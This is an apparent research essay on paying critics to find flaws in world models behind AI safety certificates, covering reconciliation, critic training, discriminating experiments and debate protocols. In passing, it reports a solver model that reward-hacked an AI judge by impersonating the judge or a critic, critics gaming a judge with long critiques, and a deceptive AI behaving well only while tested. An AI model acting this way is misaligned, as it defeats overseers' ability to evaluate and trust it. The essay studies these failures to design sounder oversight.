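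A weight of 1,200 on that question would make the generator correction worth as much as the midnight one. It wouldn't make the correction any easier to verify, since chance variation in the score grows by the same factor. It would also raise the maximum payout for that question to about £3.6m. Correcting the overall probability would earn only £10,000 of this, and critics could earn the rest only by predicting which storm days will bring double failures. Someone also has to choose the weights in advance, so a critic who finds a flaw that leads to an unlisted disaster would still earn very little.

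### Data from the wrong place, or without the right variable

Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that their rule can't fix data that don't represent the cases that matter or that lack the variables needed for better predictions. If the hospital's log covers only mild winters, it has no days on which to test the critic's cold-day rival. The payer's program also can't identify the cold days if the log has no temperatures.

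The paper offers no general solution for critics who bring new data, because the payer has no held-out sample of that data. It does suggest that if a group's error stays high after many critics have tried to reduce it, the payer should consider collecting better data about that group. Sometimes a missing variable is on record elsewhere. For example, the payer could look up past temperatures in a weather service's archive and add them to the held-out days without relying on the critic's figures.

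### Rivals that nobody can read

The framework puts no limit on how complicated *g* and *h* may be. That helps critics, but people are supposed to audit the world model, and the complexity could make that impossible. If the payer accepts a neural network as the rival for cold days, people can no longer read that part of the model, and its trustworthiness drops towards that of a trained simulator. The student team's last group was already hard to interpret because another program had picked its members. Accurate predictions don't guarantee a sound structure either, since the transformers predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

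Patches can also make a model inconsistent. Suppose the payer accepts a rival that puts the chance of a double failure on cold days at 9%, but leaves each generator's own chance of failing at 1%. That is impossible, because the generators can't fail together more often than either one fails. The forecasts of double failures have improved, but a proof based on this model would rest on contradictory probabilities.

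The payer could require rivals to be written in the same language as the world model and limit their length. That would exclude critics who can predict well but can't explain how. The payer could instead reward an opaque rival as evidence that a better prediction is possible, keep it out of the world model, and ask the author for a readable repair that does equally well. To avoid paying twice for the same flaw, the payer would have to compare later submissions with the best rival so far, rather than with the model in use.

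### Two models that disagree

A rival can be useful even if it is no better than the world model. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that if two models disagree substantially on many cases, we can use data to prove at least one of them wrong and improve it.

Suppose the models' probabilities differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. The procedure works as follows:

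1. Divide these cases into those where the first model gives the higher probability and those where the second does. At least one of the two sets contains α/2 of all cases or more.
2. On that set, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the actual frequency of the event.
3. Shift that model's predictions on the set by the size of its average error, Δ. If the set has a share μ of all cases, the model's expected squared error falls by exactly μΔ².
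4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases.

Each round lowers one model's error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the models' initial squared errors, it takes at most 16(*B*₁ + *B*₂)/(αε²) rounds. The amount of data required doesn't depend on how complicated the models are.

Suppose a pump fails more often in cold weeks and when its filter is old. The world model uses only the temperature, and the rival uses only the filter's age. The four combinations of cold or warm week and old or new filter are equally common.

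| Kind of week | True chance of failure | World model | Rival | Both after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, old filter | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Cold, new filter | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Mild, old filter | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Mild, new filter | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. The rival doesn't beat the world model on any kind of week, so the critic couldn't use the rival in a certificate of sub-optimality. But the two models disagree in half the weeks, and correcting them in those weeks halves the avoidable part of the world model's squared error. A payer could reward the critic for that reduction. A critic who submitted random numbers would usually earn nothing, because the procedure would correct the random numbers and leave a calibrated world model unchanged.

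In the last column, the models agree everywhere but are still wrong in half the weeks. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees agreement, not truth. If the tolerance ε were one percentage point, the procedure would treat 0.01% and 0.3% as agreement, and the false assumption about the generators would go uncorrected.

*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta et al., 2025) reports 4,517 runs of the procedure on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income and criminal reoffending. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256, and nearly every run removed all disagreement. However, the paper counted predictions as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 20 percentage points, which is very coarse for a safety case.

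The method also extends to estimates of what an action causes, which is closer to what a world model needs. This version assumes that every kind of case had some chance of receiving the action and some chance of not receiving it. That assumption fails for the heaters in the hospital's generator house if the AI system never switches them on.

### Critics who can't build a rival

Some critics know that a model is wrong but can't produce a better one. Roth and colleagues partly solve this with what they call a contestable model. The critic submits only a group, as in a subgroup audit, and if the model's average prediction for that group is far enough off, the payer shifts the group's predictions. In the generator example, a critic who names only the cold storm days gets the same 0.0028 reduction in loss as one who also submits the 30% forecast.

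Hard cases don't trigger payments under this rule, because a model that assigns 50% to heads in a coin toss has a high error but the right average. But a critic earns nothing for finding errors that cancel out within a group unless it can also work out how to divide the group. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest a different kind of help, in which the payer provides tools that automatically train a rival model for any group the critic names.

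Neither approach helps a critic whose objection is an argument, such as "these failures share a cause". For such critics, the payer could give the critique to the author, let the author revise the model, and reward the critic for the improvement.

### Paying for the improvement after a revision

AI developers already train critics this way, though not on world models. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a method in which one model writes a critique, another produces several revised answers, and the critic's reward depends on how those compare with the original. *RefCritic* (2025) adds a second reward for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. This seems wise, since the *Critique-RL* experiments had trouble with critics that were better at giving helpful feedback than at judging answers.

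Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, changed how the reward measures improvement. If a revision raises a score from *s*₀ to *s*₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic receives

$$\ln\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}$$

where η is a small positive constant. Ignoring η, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about twelve times as much as one from 0.10 to 0.15. This would suit a payer who wants critics to keep looking for the last flaws in a good model. A critic also can't gain by splitting one improvement into several steps, and it loses the same amount if a revision makes things worse.

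The critic was trained together with the AI agent it criticised, on tasks such as online shopping and searching for information. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 77.9 on four benchmarks with this method, compared with 70.6 with ordinary training without a critic. When the critic was frozen during training, its feedback became less useful as the agent improved.

The main difficulty is deciding how much credit the critic deserves for an improvement. A capable author may fix a world model without using the critique, and a weak one may fail to act on a good critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, separated the critic's effect from the author's in tests on writing tasks. An AI judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly better on average. Larger author models,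 given the same critiques, followed them more closely and improved their texts much more.

Kim and colleagues therefore had an AI judge read the original, the critique and the revision together. The judge scored whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the author followed it and whether that weakness improved. A critic with 8 billion parameters trained on this score was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training, and more useful than critics trained only on the quality of the revision. The method is only as reliable as the judge, though. Where a model's quality can be measured, one could instead ask the author to revise it twice, once with the critique and once with only a request to look again, and reward the critic for the difference in score between the two revisions.

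How the author responds to false criticism also matters. In *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice science questions, received a comment and answered again. The comments disputed, queried or supported the answer without giving evidence. Even the large model Qwen3-max fell from 51% to 49% accuracy on biology questions after such comments.

*ReCrit* trains the author rather than the critic. The author gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and loses 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. With this training and an extra step that settled the final answer, a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after a comment rose from 45% to 56%. Rewarding only the correctness of the final answer had almost no effect. But the model trained with *ReCrit* also changed its answers more readily overall, and the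 share of questions on which it abandoned a right answer rose from 2.7% to 4.6%. If a world model's author behaved like this, critics could damage the world model with baseless objections, so the payer would need to check each revision before adopting it.

The author's incentives could also cause problems. An author that earns a share of the improvement has a reason to submit a poor first draft, and one that is penalized for every flaw it admits has a reason to ignore good critiques. Using a separate AI to make the revisions avoids both problems. *ProCrit* (2026) trains critics for a system that detects sarcasm in posts with images. It sends each critique to a frozen copy of the system, rewards the critique if the revision is visibly better, and otherwise counts it as neutral, which discourages vague advice.

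Under that rule, though, the generator critic would probably still receive no reward. Even if the reviser accepted the argument about cold fuel and rewrote the model correctly, the improvement wouldn't show up on any log that lacks a double failure.

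## Paying when a critic's experiment separates two models

If the log lacks the evidence a critic needs, someone can run an experiment to produce it. A discriminating experiment is a test chosen because two models predict clearly different results for it. The critic who doubts that the hospital's generators fail independently could ask the hospital to switch off the first generator on a severely cold day and see whether the second keeps running. A few such trials can provide as much evidence as decades of storms.

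### The contract

1. The critic describes the experiment, its possible results and the conditions that make a trial valid. Here, the fuel in the second tank must be below −15 °C, and the engine must carry the load it would carry in a storm.
2. The critic records its probability for each result. A program reads the world model's probabilities directly from the model, so the author can't hedge.
3. A neutral party runs the trials for a fixed fee, and keeps the critic and the author away from the equipment.
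4. The payer's program compares the results with both sets of predictions and pays the critic.

The world model ignores temperature, so it gives the second generator a 1% chance of failing in each trial. The critic gives it 30%. If the payment is the difference between their logarithmic scores, at £1,000 per unit, the critic earns about £3,400 when the generator fails and owes about £350 when it doesn't. On average, the critic gains £778 a trial if its probability is right and loses £309 if the model's is right.

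If the payer covers the whole cost of the trials, critics have no reason to avoid expensive experiments, and if critics cover it, only rich and confident ones will propose any. One compromise is a refundable deposit. Suppose ten trials cost £10,000, which the critic pays in advance. It gets the money back, plus a prize, if its betting score against the model reaches 20 during the trials. That happens 87% of the time if the critic is right and 2% of the time if the model is. With a £10,000 prize, the critic should go ahead only if it thinks it is at least 56% likely to be right. A £40,000 prize lowers that threshold to 21%, which may suit a payer who wants to hear about less certain worries. The prize isn't a proper scoring rule, though, so critics might distort their forecasts to improve their chance of reaching 20.

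The result may be ambiguous. One failure in ten trials can leave the critic with a betting score of 1.3, which is almost no evidence either way. Under the score-difference rule, the payer doesn't need a verdict and pays about £280. Under the prize rule, the two sides should agree beforehand whether to split the cost or run more trials. They should also let the neutral party rule on whether each trial is valid before anyone knows its result, so that the loser can't get a trial thrown out afterwards by blaming the thermometer.

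### Four trials instead of 410 storm days

If the critic is right, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of

$$0.30 \ln \frac{0.30}{0.01} + 0.70 \ln \frac{0.70}{0.99} \approx 0.78$$

per trial. At that rate it takes about four trials to reach a factor of 20, compared with about 410 storm days for a critic who only forecasts double failures. The critic could get there even sooner, since one failure in the first two trials is enough, and the chance of that is 51%.

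The calculation assumes that switching off a generator in the cold reproduces the conditions of a natural failure, but it may not. The fuel might thicken only after two days of cold, or the staff might warm the engine before a planned test. If only half of the trials reproduce the right conditions, the second generator fails in about 15% of them and the critic needs about 13 trials. If only a quarter do, the critic loses money on average, even though it is right about storms.

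The test could also cause failures that would never happen naturally. A sudden stop might send a surge through the wiring that trips the second generator, and the payer would then reward the critic for a flaw that doesn't exist. Running some trials on mild days would help distinguish the two causes, because thick fuel would cause failures only in the cold, while a surge would cause them in any weather.

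### Choosing the experiment

A common way to choose between experiments is by expected information gain. Suppose the payer gives each candidate model *m* a probability, and let *H* be the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which measures how uncertain the payer is. An experiment *d* with possible results *y* has an expected information gain of

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(m) - H(m \mid y, d)\big]$$

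If the payer thinks the world model and the critic are equally likely to be right, *H* starts at 0.69. One cold-day trial removes 0.098 of that on average. Watching one storm day for a double failure removes 0.00085, so the trial removes about 115 times as much.

The best experiment depends on what the payer wants to know. Overload could also explain the double failures, and it predicts a different result when someone switches the first generator off. In the critic's figures, the second generator fails in 30% of the cases where the first does. If overload is the cause, these include cases where the second failed first and caused the first to fail. Switching off the first generator excludes those cases, so the second would fail in only about 18% of trials. The table treats the three explanations as equally likely.

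| Experiment | Second fails: world model | Second fails: cold fuel | Second fails: overload | Information about which explanation is right | Information about whether the world model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stopped, cold day | 1% | 30% | 18% | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| First stopped, mild day | 1% | 0% | 18% | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| Both running, cold storm day | 1% | 30% | 1% | 0.099 | 0.033 |

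A payer who mainly wants to know whether to withdraw the safety certificate should stop the first generator on a cold day. Leaving both running is better for finding the cause, but it can't distinguish the world model from overload.

Statisticians worked on this problem long before AI critics existed. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguished research that aims to discover a mechanism from research that only needs to estimate an output, which is close to the difference between structural flaws and wrong numbers. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, review the methods. The oldest, from Hunter and Reiner in 1965, is to test where the models' predictions differ most. Box and Hill objected that this ignores noise and uncertainty about the models' parameters. For two models and one measurement, their criterion is

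$$\pi_1\pi_2\left[\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2} - 2 + (f_1 - f_2)^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\right)\right]$$

where *f* is each model's prediction, σ² is the variance around it and π is the model's current probability. Suppose two models of the vaccine store differ by 2 °C in one test, where readings have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and by 1 °C in another, where the standard deviation is 0.25 °C. Hunter and Reiner's rule picks the first test. Box and Hill's criterion scores the second sixteen times higher.

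The formula is an upper bound on the expected drop in entropy, and Olofsson and colleagues note that critics in 1970 found it strange to maximise an upper bound. According to *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019), even the exact expected drop sometimes favours one experiment when another is always more likely to lead to the right conclusion.

Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion from 1975, called T-optimality, seems especially useful for a payer, because it allows for an author who adjusts the model after losing. As *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) explains, it holds one model fixed and looks for the design that maximises the other model's smallest possible deviation from it. If a design ξ puts a share ξ(*x*) of the trials under condition *x*, the quantity to maximise is

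$$T(\xi) = \min_{\theta} \sum_x \xi(x)\,\big[\eta_1(x) - \eta_2(x, \theta)\big]^2$$

where η₁ is the fixed model's prediction and θ stands for the settings that the other model's author can change. Suppose all the trials take place on cold days. The author could raise the generator's failure rate from 1% to 30%, leave temperature out of the model and fit the results perfectly, so *T* is zero. If half the trials take place on mild days, the critic predicts 30% and 0%. The best single rate is then 15%, which is wrong by 15 percentage points on both kinds of day. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) describes such designs as roughly maximising the power of a test between the two models. *KL-optimum designs* (2012) replaces the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for the cold-day trial is the 0.78 calculated above.

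Most of these criteria assume that at least one of the models is right. Olofsson and colleagues describe a safeguard from Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti, who tested each model separately and discarded any whose errors were larger than the known noise could explain. This test can reject every model, so a payer who used it could reward a critic for discrediting the world model without accepting the critic's replacement.

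### AI systems that design experiments

For *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated environments, of systems such as predators and prey or the spread of a disease, in which language models choose experiments and then make predictions. They compared the information gain of each model's experiments with that of the best of 100 random ones. GPT-4o came closest, but all the models they tested struggled. Background knowledge often didn't help, because models sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal fades symmetrically around a central point, and kept it despite new results. A critic that did this would be bad at noticing when its own experiment had proved it wrong. However, these models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable.

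Newer systems often choose experiments by calculation. In Murphy (2026), *Model Discovery Agent*, a language model proposes rival models, and a separate program fits them to the data and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. Murphy tested the system on simulations of chemical reactions, diabetic patients and neurons, and it needed less data than the alternatives to learn to predict new experiments. For one reaction, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, its error after 15 experiments was 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05. An earlier system had an error of 0.75, with a formula that raised temperature to the power of 25.8. On another reaction, however, the earlier system passed and Murphy's failed.

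The same division of labour could make payments fairer. The critic would supply the rival model, and the payer's program would choose the experiment, so the critic couldn't pick a test that favoured its own model.

Picking the largest disagreement isn't always best, because earlier experiments may already have settled it. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) presents a rule based only on what remains unresolved. In a simulated system with eight uncertain mechanisms, this rule found the best available experiment in 65% of trials, compared with 2% for a rule based on disagreement. With two mechanisms the rules tied every time, so a payer with a single disputed assumption probably doesn't need the more complicated one.

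Their system also checks whether any of its candidate models fits. They simulated three ways the body could process a drug, none of which was in the system's library. The system first settled on a wrong model, then withdrew the claim as the misfit grew. They also applied the check to 40 successes reported by an automated materials laboratory. It flagged all four that later analysis found inconclusive and four of the 36 that the analysis confirmed.

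To settle whether heating the generator house prevents failures, a contract could also require the hospital's AI system to switch the heaters on for a random half of the cold test days. Even then, the payer may not learn the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict similar results for the same interventions. Murphy therefore scores the system on its predictions and not on whether it found the true mechanism. A critic who has the right mechanism can't win a bet against a world model that predicts the same results, even if the model's mechanism is wrong.

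### Rewarding error that can still shrink

We could also drop the rival model and reward an AI for finding situations that the world model predicts badly. This runs into the well-known "noisy TV" problem, where an AI rewarded for prediction errors keeps watching a screen of random static because nobody can predict it. Rewarding expected information gain avoids this problem, because tossing a coin can't help us choose between two models that both give it a 50% chance of landing heads.

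Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, avoid it with a single world model. The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$r = e(s, a) - \varphi(s, a)$$

where *e* is the world model's current error and φ is an estimate of the error that will remain after training. The "critic" in the title is the network that learns φ, and it doesn't look for flaws in the sense used here. It has an easier job than the world model, since it only has to learn how unpredictable each situation is.

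The method was tested on a grid of 900 cells. In half of them the AI always sees the same pattern, and in the other half it sees new random static on every visit. The table gives the world model's average error on the predictable cells after 35,000 steps.

| What the AI earns a reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| The world model's error | 7.11 |
| The drop in error after one training step | 2.94 |
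| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above the learned estimate φ | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

Two of the simpler rewards did worse than giving no reward. The grid is a very simple test, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tried the method in richer environments.

Bhaskara and Wang note a more serious limitation for structural flaws, which is that φ also absorbs any error this particular world model can't reduce. A generator model without temperature can't learn which days are dangerous, however long it trains, so φ would eventually count those failures as noise and the reward would fall to zero. A critic with a rival model that includes temperature could still win its bets. The φ-based reward therefore seems better at finding where a model needs more training than at finding variables its author left out.

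### Rivals who agreed on a test in advance

Scientists have tried a similar contract without the payments, called adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered. Researchers with opposing views identify where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence together and publish the result whichever side it favours (*Bioethics and the value of disagreement*).

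*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind, which tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, which the team registered in advance. Neutral laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

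A prediction of each theory failed. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appears and another when it disappears, but the second burst was missing. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised for as long as someone sees the image, but the synchrony was brief. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. They said the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results of differing importance and reliability.

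*Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a later project in which researchers register their predictions and will compare theories of consciousness with a Bayesian analysis. The experiment contract similarly records probabilities for every result, which leaves less to argue about than a list of passes and failures.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent more. Most found the work harder than usual but better, and 27 would do it again. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project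 that had finished or nearly finished.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026) describes a more hopeful case, in which an AI tool helped two camps state their claims precisely and structure their disagreement. Their confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study had no comparison group, so the AI tool may not have caused the convergence.

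Payers shouldn't wait for the loser to concede, and they should expect to fund more than one experiment on a broad dispute. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a decade-long debate. Many disputes about world models should be easier to resolve, because they concern a single probability that both sides have already written down.

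### Blaming the test

A theory makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the equipment, the conditions and how the theory applies to the case, so the side whose prediction fails can blame one of those assumptions. Before giving their results, Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists could revise their claims about which brain areas matter and keep the mathematical core.

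This matters less for a world model, because the safety proof depends on all of it. If a prediction fails because the model's fuel assumption is wrong, rather than its independence assumption, the certificate is still unsound and the critic has still earned its money. The author can repair the fuel assumption, but the repaired model must make its own predictions for the next trial.

The excuse is stronger when the assumption is part of the test but not the world model. For example, the author may be right that hospital staff never switch a generator off so abruptly in a storm, and the world model could be fine. The contract can reduce such disputes by requiring both sides to list their doubts about the test before it starts. The payer could then run control trials for the most plausible doubts and give little weight to excuses raised later.

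### Events that nobody can stage

A payer can't arrange a pandemic to see whose model of it is better. But a disaster often depends on a chain of smaller events, and the critic may doubt only one of them. For example, a hospital can get strong evidence about double failures by testing its second generator while the main power supply is working, when no patients depend on the result.

Some doubtful links are unsafe to test, and people and AI systems may behave differently in a test. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine an earlier safety record. They also warn that a deceptive AI system could recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If the critic disputes how the world model describes such a system's behaviour, good behaviour in a staged trial is weak evidence unless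 the system can't tell the trial from real use. A simulation avoids the danger of a real test, but the payer then has to trust a second world model.

### Experiments that don't bear on safety

Critics paid for winning experiments will look for the ones that are easiest to win. For example, the world model may be badly wrong about how loud the generators are, and a critic could easily prove it with a microphone, but nobody's safety depends on the noise level.

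Before funding an experiment, the payer can check whether the disagreement affects the verifier's verdict. A program runs the verifier twice, first with the world model and then with the critic's figures in place of the disputed ones, and the payer funds the experiment only if the verdict changes. The cold-fuel claim passes this check, but raising each generator's failure rate from 1% to 1.1% doesn't change the verdict, so the payer wouldn't fund an experiment to test it.

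The screen would also reject critiques of small errors that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Critics should be able to submit a group of corrections as one claim, though they would have to pay for more trials to prove it. The verifier checks only what the safety specification covers. If the specification omits exhaust fumes reaching the wards, the screen would reject a critic's claim about that danger even if the critic could prove it in one afternoon.

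## Letting judges or a debate decide whether an objection is sound

Suppose the hospital is still under construction, so it has no storm log and no generators to test in the cold. The author's world model treats the generators' failures as independent, but a critic suspects that cold fuel could stop both. No bet will resolve before the hospital opens. The payer can still ask a judge, human or AI, whether the critic's reasons are good, and pay according to the verdict.

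Under this rule, a critic can earn money for an argument, including an objection that more data wouldn't settle, such as the claim that a safety specification should have mentioned exhaust fumes. The payer may reward whatever convinces the judge, even if the objection is unsound.

### From objection to payment

A workable procedure might go like this:

1. The critic states which assumption it attacks, which safety conclusion depends on it, its reasons, and what would change its mind. Here it attacks the line that multiplies the two failure rates. The conclusion at stake is that both generators fail on at most 0.1% of storm days, and a contract for winter-grade fuel would satisfy the critic.
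2. A program removes the assumption and runs the verifier again. Without independence, a double failure could happen on anything up to 1% of storm days, so the certificate no longer holds.
3. The author concedes, repairs the model or defends the assumption with evidence. Critics can attack any new assumption it brings in.
4. The judge sees the disputed part of the model, both sides' statements and the documents they cite, but not who the critic is or how much money is at stake. It decides whether the author has justified the assumption.
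5. The payer turns the verdict into money using a scale published in advance.

The scale could look like this, with invented amounts:

| Finding | Result for the critic |
|---|---|
| The assumption is false and the certificate depends on it | £10,000 |
| The assumption is unjustified and the certificate depends on it | £4,000 |
| The assumption is unjustified but the certificate holds without it | £200 |
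| The author has justified the assumption | Loses its deposit |

The verifier does much of the grading here, so less of the critic's reward depends on persuading the judge. If an AI judge gives different answers on different runs, whoever rewards the critic can run the judge several times and set the reward in proportion to the votes that the objection is sound.

The right deposit depends on how often the judge is wrong. Let *t* be the chance that the judge upholds a sound objection, and *f* the chance that it upholds a baseless one. With a prize *R* and a deposit *D*, sound objections are profitable on average and baseless ones are not if

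$$R\,\frac{f}{1-f} < D < R\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a judge that upholds 80% of sound objections (*t*) and 20% of baseless ones (*f*), any deposit between £1,000 and £16,000 works with a £4,000 prize. Some deposit works whenever *t* is greater than *f*, but *f* will rise as critics learn what convinces the judge, so a mediocre judge may not remain good enough.

### Narrowing the dispute

A judge may be unable to evaluate an objection like "independence is unjustified here" as a whole. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, is meant to help. Two AI systems argue before a judge, each attacking a specific part of the other's case, until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A dispute over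 a large software change narrows to one function, then to a library that the function uses, and then to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

The generator dispute could narrow in a similar way. The author argues that the generators have separate tanks and starters, so nothing connects them. The critic replies that both tanks will hold the same diesel, which thickens below −10 °C according to the engine manual. The author says the supplier will deliver winter-grade fuel. The critic then cites the clause in the supply contract that allows ordinary diesel all year, so the judge only has to read that clause.

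That clause shows that the generators share a possible cause of failure, so the author can't simply multiply their failure rates. How often both would fail is still unknown. The certificate is wrong only if the second generator fails in more than 10% of the cases where the first does, and there is no evidence in the documents on whether thick fuel would have that effect. The judge could therefore award the critic £4,000, but not £10,000.

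Defending independence is harder than attacking it, because one shared cause of failure is enough to undermine it and nobody can check that a list of excluded causes is complete. Even if the contract had specified winter-grade fuel, the generators could still share another cause of failure, such as overload, a flood or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Requiring critics to name a shared cause seems better than requiring the author to rule out every one, which would let critics win by objecting to every multiplication in the model. Critics would earn nothing for suspecting a cause they can't identify, but a named cause at least gives the author something to fix.

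Some flaws involve no false statement. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies AI solutions to science problems that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding a number by repeated trial when the problem was meant to test analysis. Every step in such a solution can be correct. When a checker looked for faulty steps, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged used shortcuts. A world model with the wrong level of detail may be similar, since everything it states could be true.

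### When nobody can find the error

A critic may also know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still insist that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no actual factor. At least one of these claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible for both sides. An opponent who has to pick a range to dispute will probably pick the wrong one and lose.

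Prover-estimator debate removes the need to pick. For a world model, the author would be the prover and the critic the estimator.

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for whether the subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim. The prover gains if it correctly predicted how the estimator's new probabilities would conflict with the old one, and the estimator loses the same amount.
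5. In the last round, the judge's own answer replaces the estimator's probabilities. The stakes grow from round to round, so an estimator can't profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, and can show only that the estimator was off by 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The prover earns very little, even though the estimator never found the flaw. This could reward hunches like those Saunders and colleagues observed in language models, which detected flaws they couldn't put into words.

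An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition.) If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because one error in a randomly chosen subclaim overturns the conclusion, even though each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong. If a conclusion rests on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them agree, ρ is only 4.

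The number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 for the argument from studies and 1,000 for the one that needs every subclaim. Safety proofs tend to need every subclaim, since a proof usually fails if any of its assumptions does. An author with a correct but fragile argument would lose the debate, and the hospital would go without a certificate it deserved. Redundancy lowers ρ, which is 3 if all three of the hospital's safeguards must work but 1.5 if any two are enough.

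An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover even without these assumptions, but only on average over many questions. The bound on its computation also includes a factor of 2^(3*q) for *q* subclaims, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. Long arguments would therefore need to be split into several levels with few subclaims at each.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol that handles the same problems. The critic either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to dispute. In the paper's example, an author says that a statistical modelling assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers support it. If most of them don't, the author must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic who checks one of the supposedly supportive papers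 at random has at least a one in four chance of catching an error. If the author instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, the critic might have to check all 50 to find an error, but it can win by pointing out that a single error would overturn the majority.

This protocol works on each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats the judge as a black box needs at least about ρ^*d* queries, so fragile arguments will still take many queries to check. Both theories assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly, so neither protocol helps if the judge would misread the fuel contract.

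### Training critics against an AI judge

The most relevant experiment is in Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the training reward. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers did not train the judge, and in the main experiment they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

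| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic helped mainly by keeping the solver's accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included passages that impersonated the judge or a critic.

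That is encouraging for anyone who wants better authors, but the critics' behaviour is less encouraging. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, and they think critics will hack the judge unless something restricts them. The cold-fuel objection fits within 150 words, but a subtler objection might need more.

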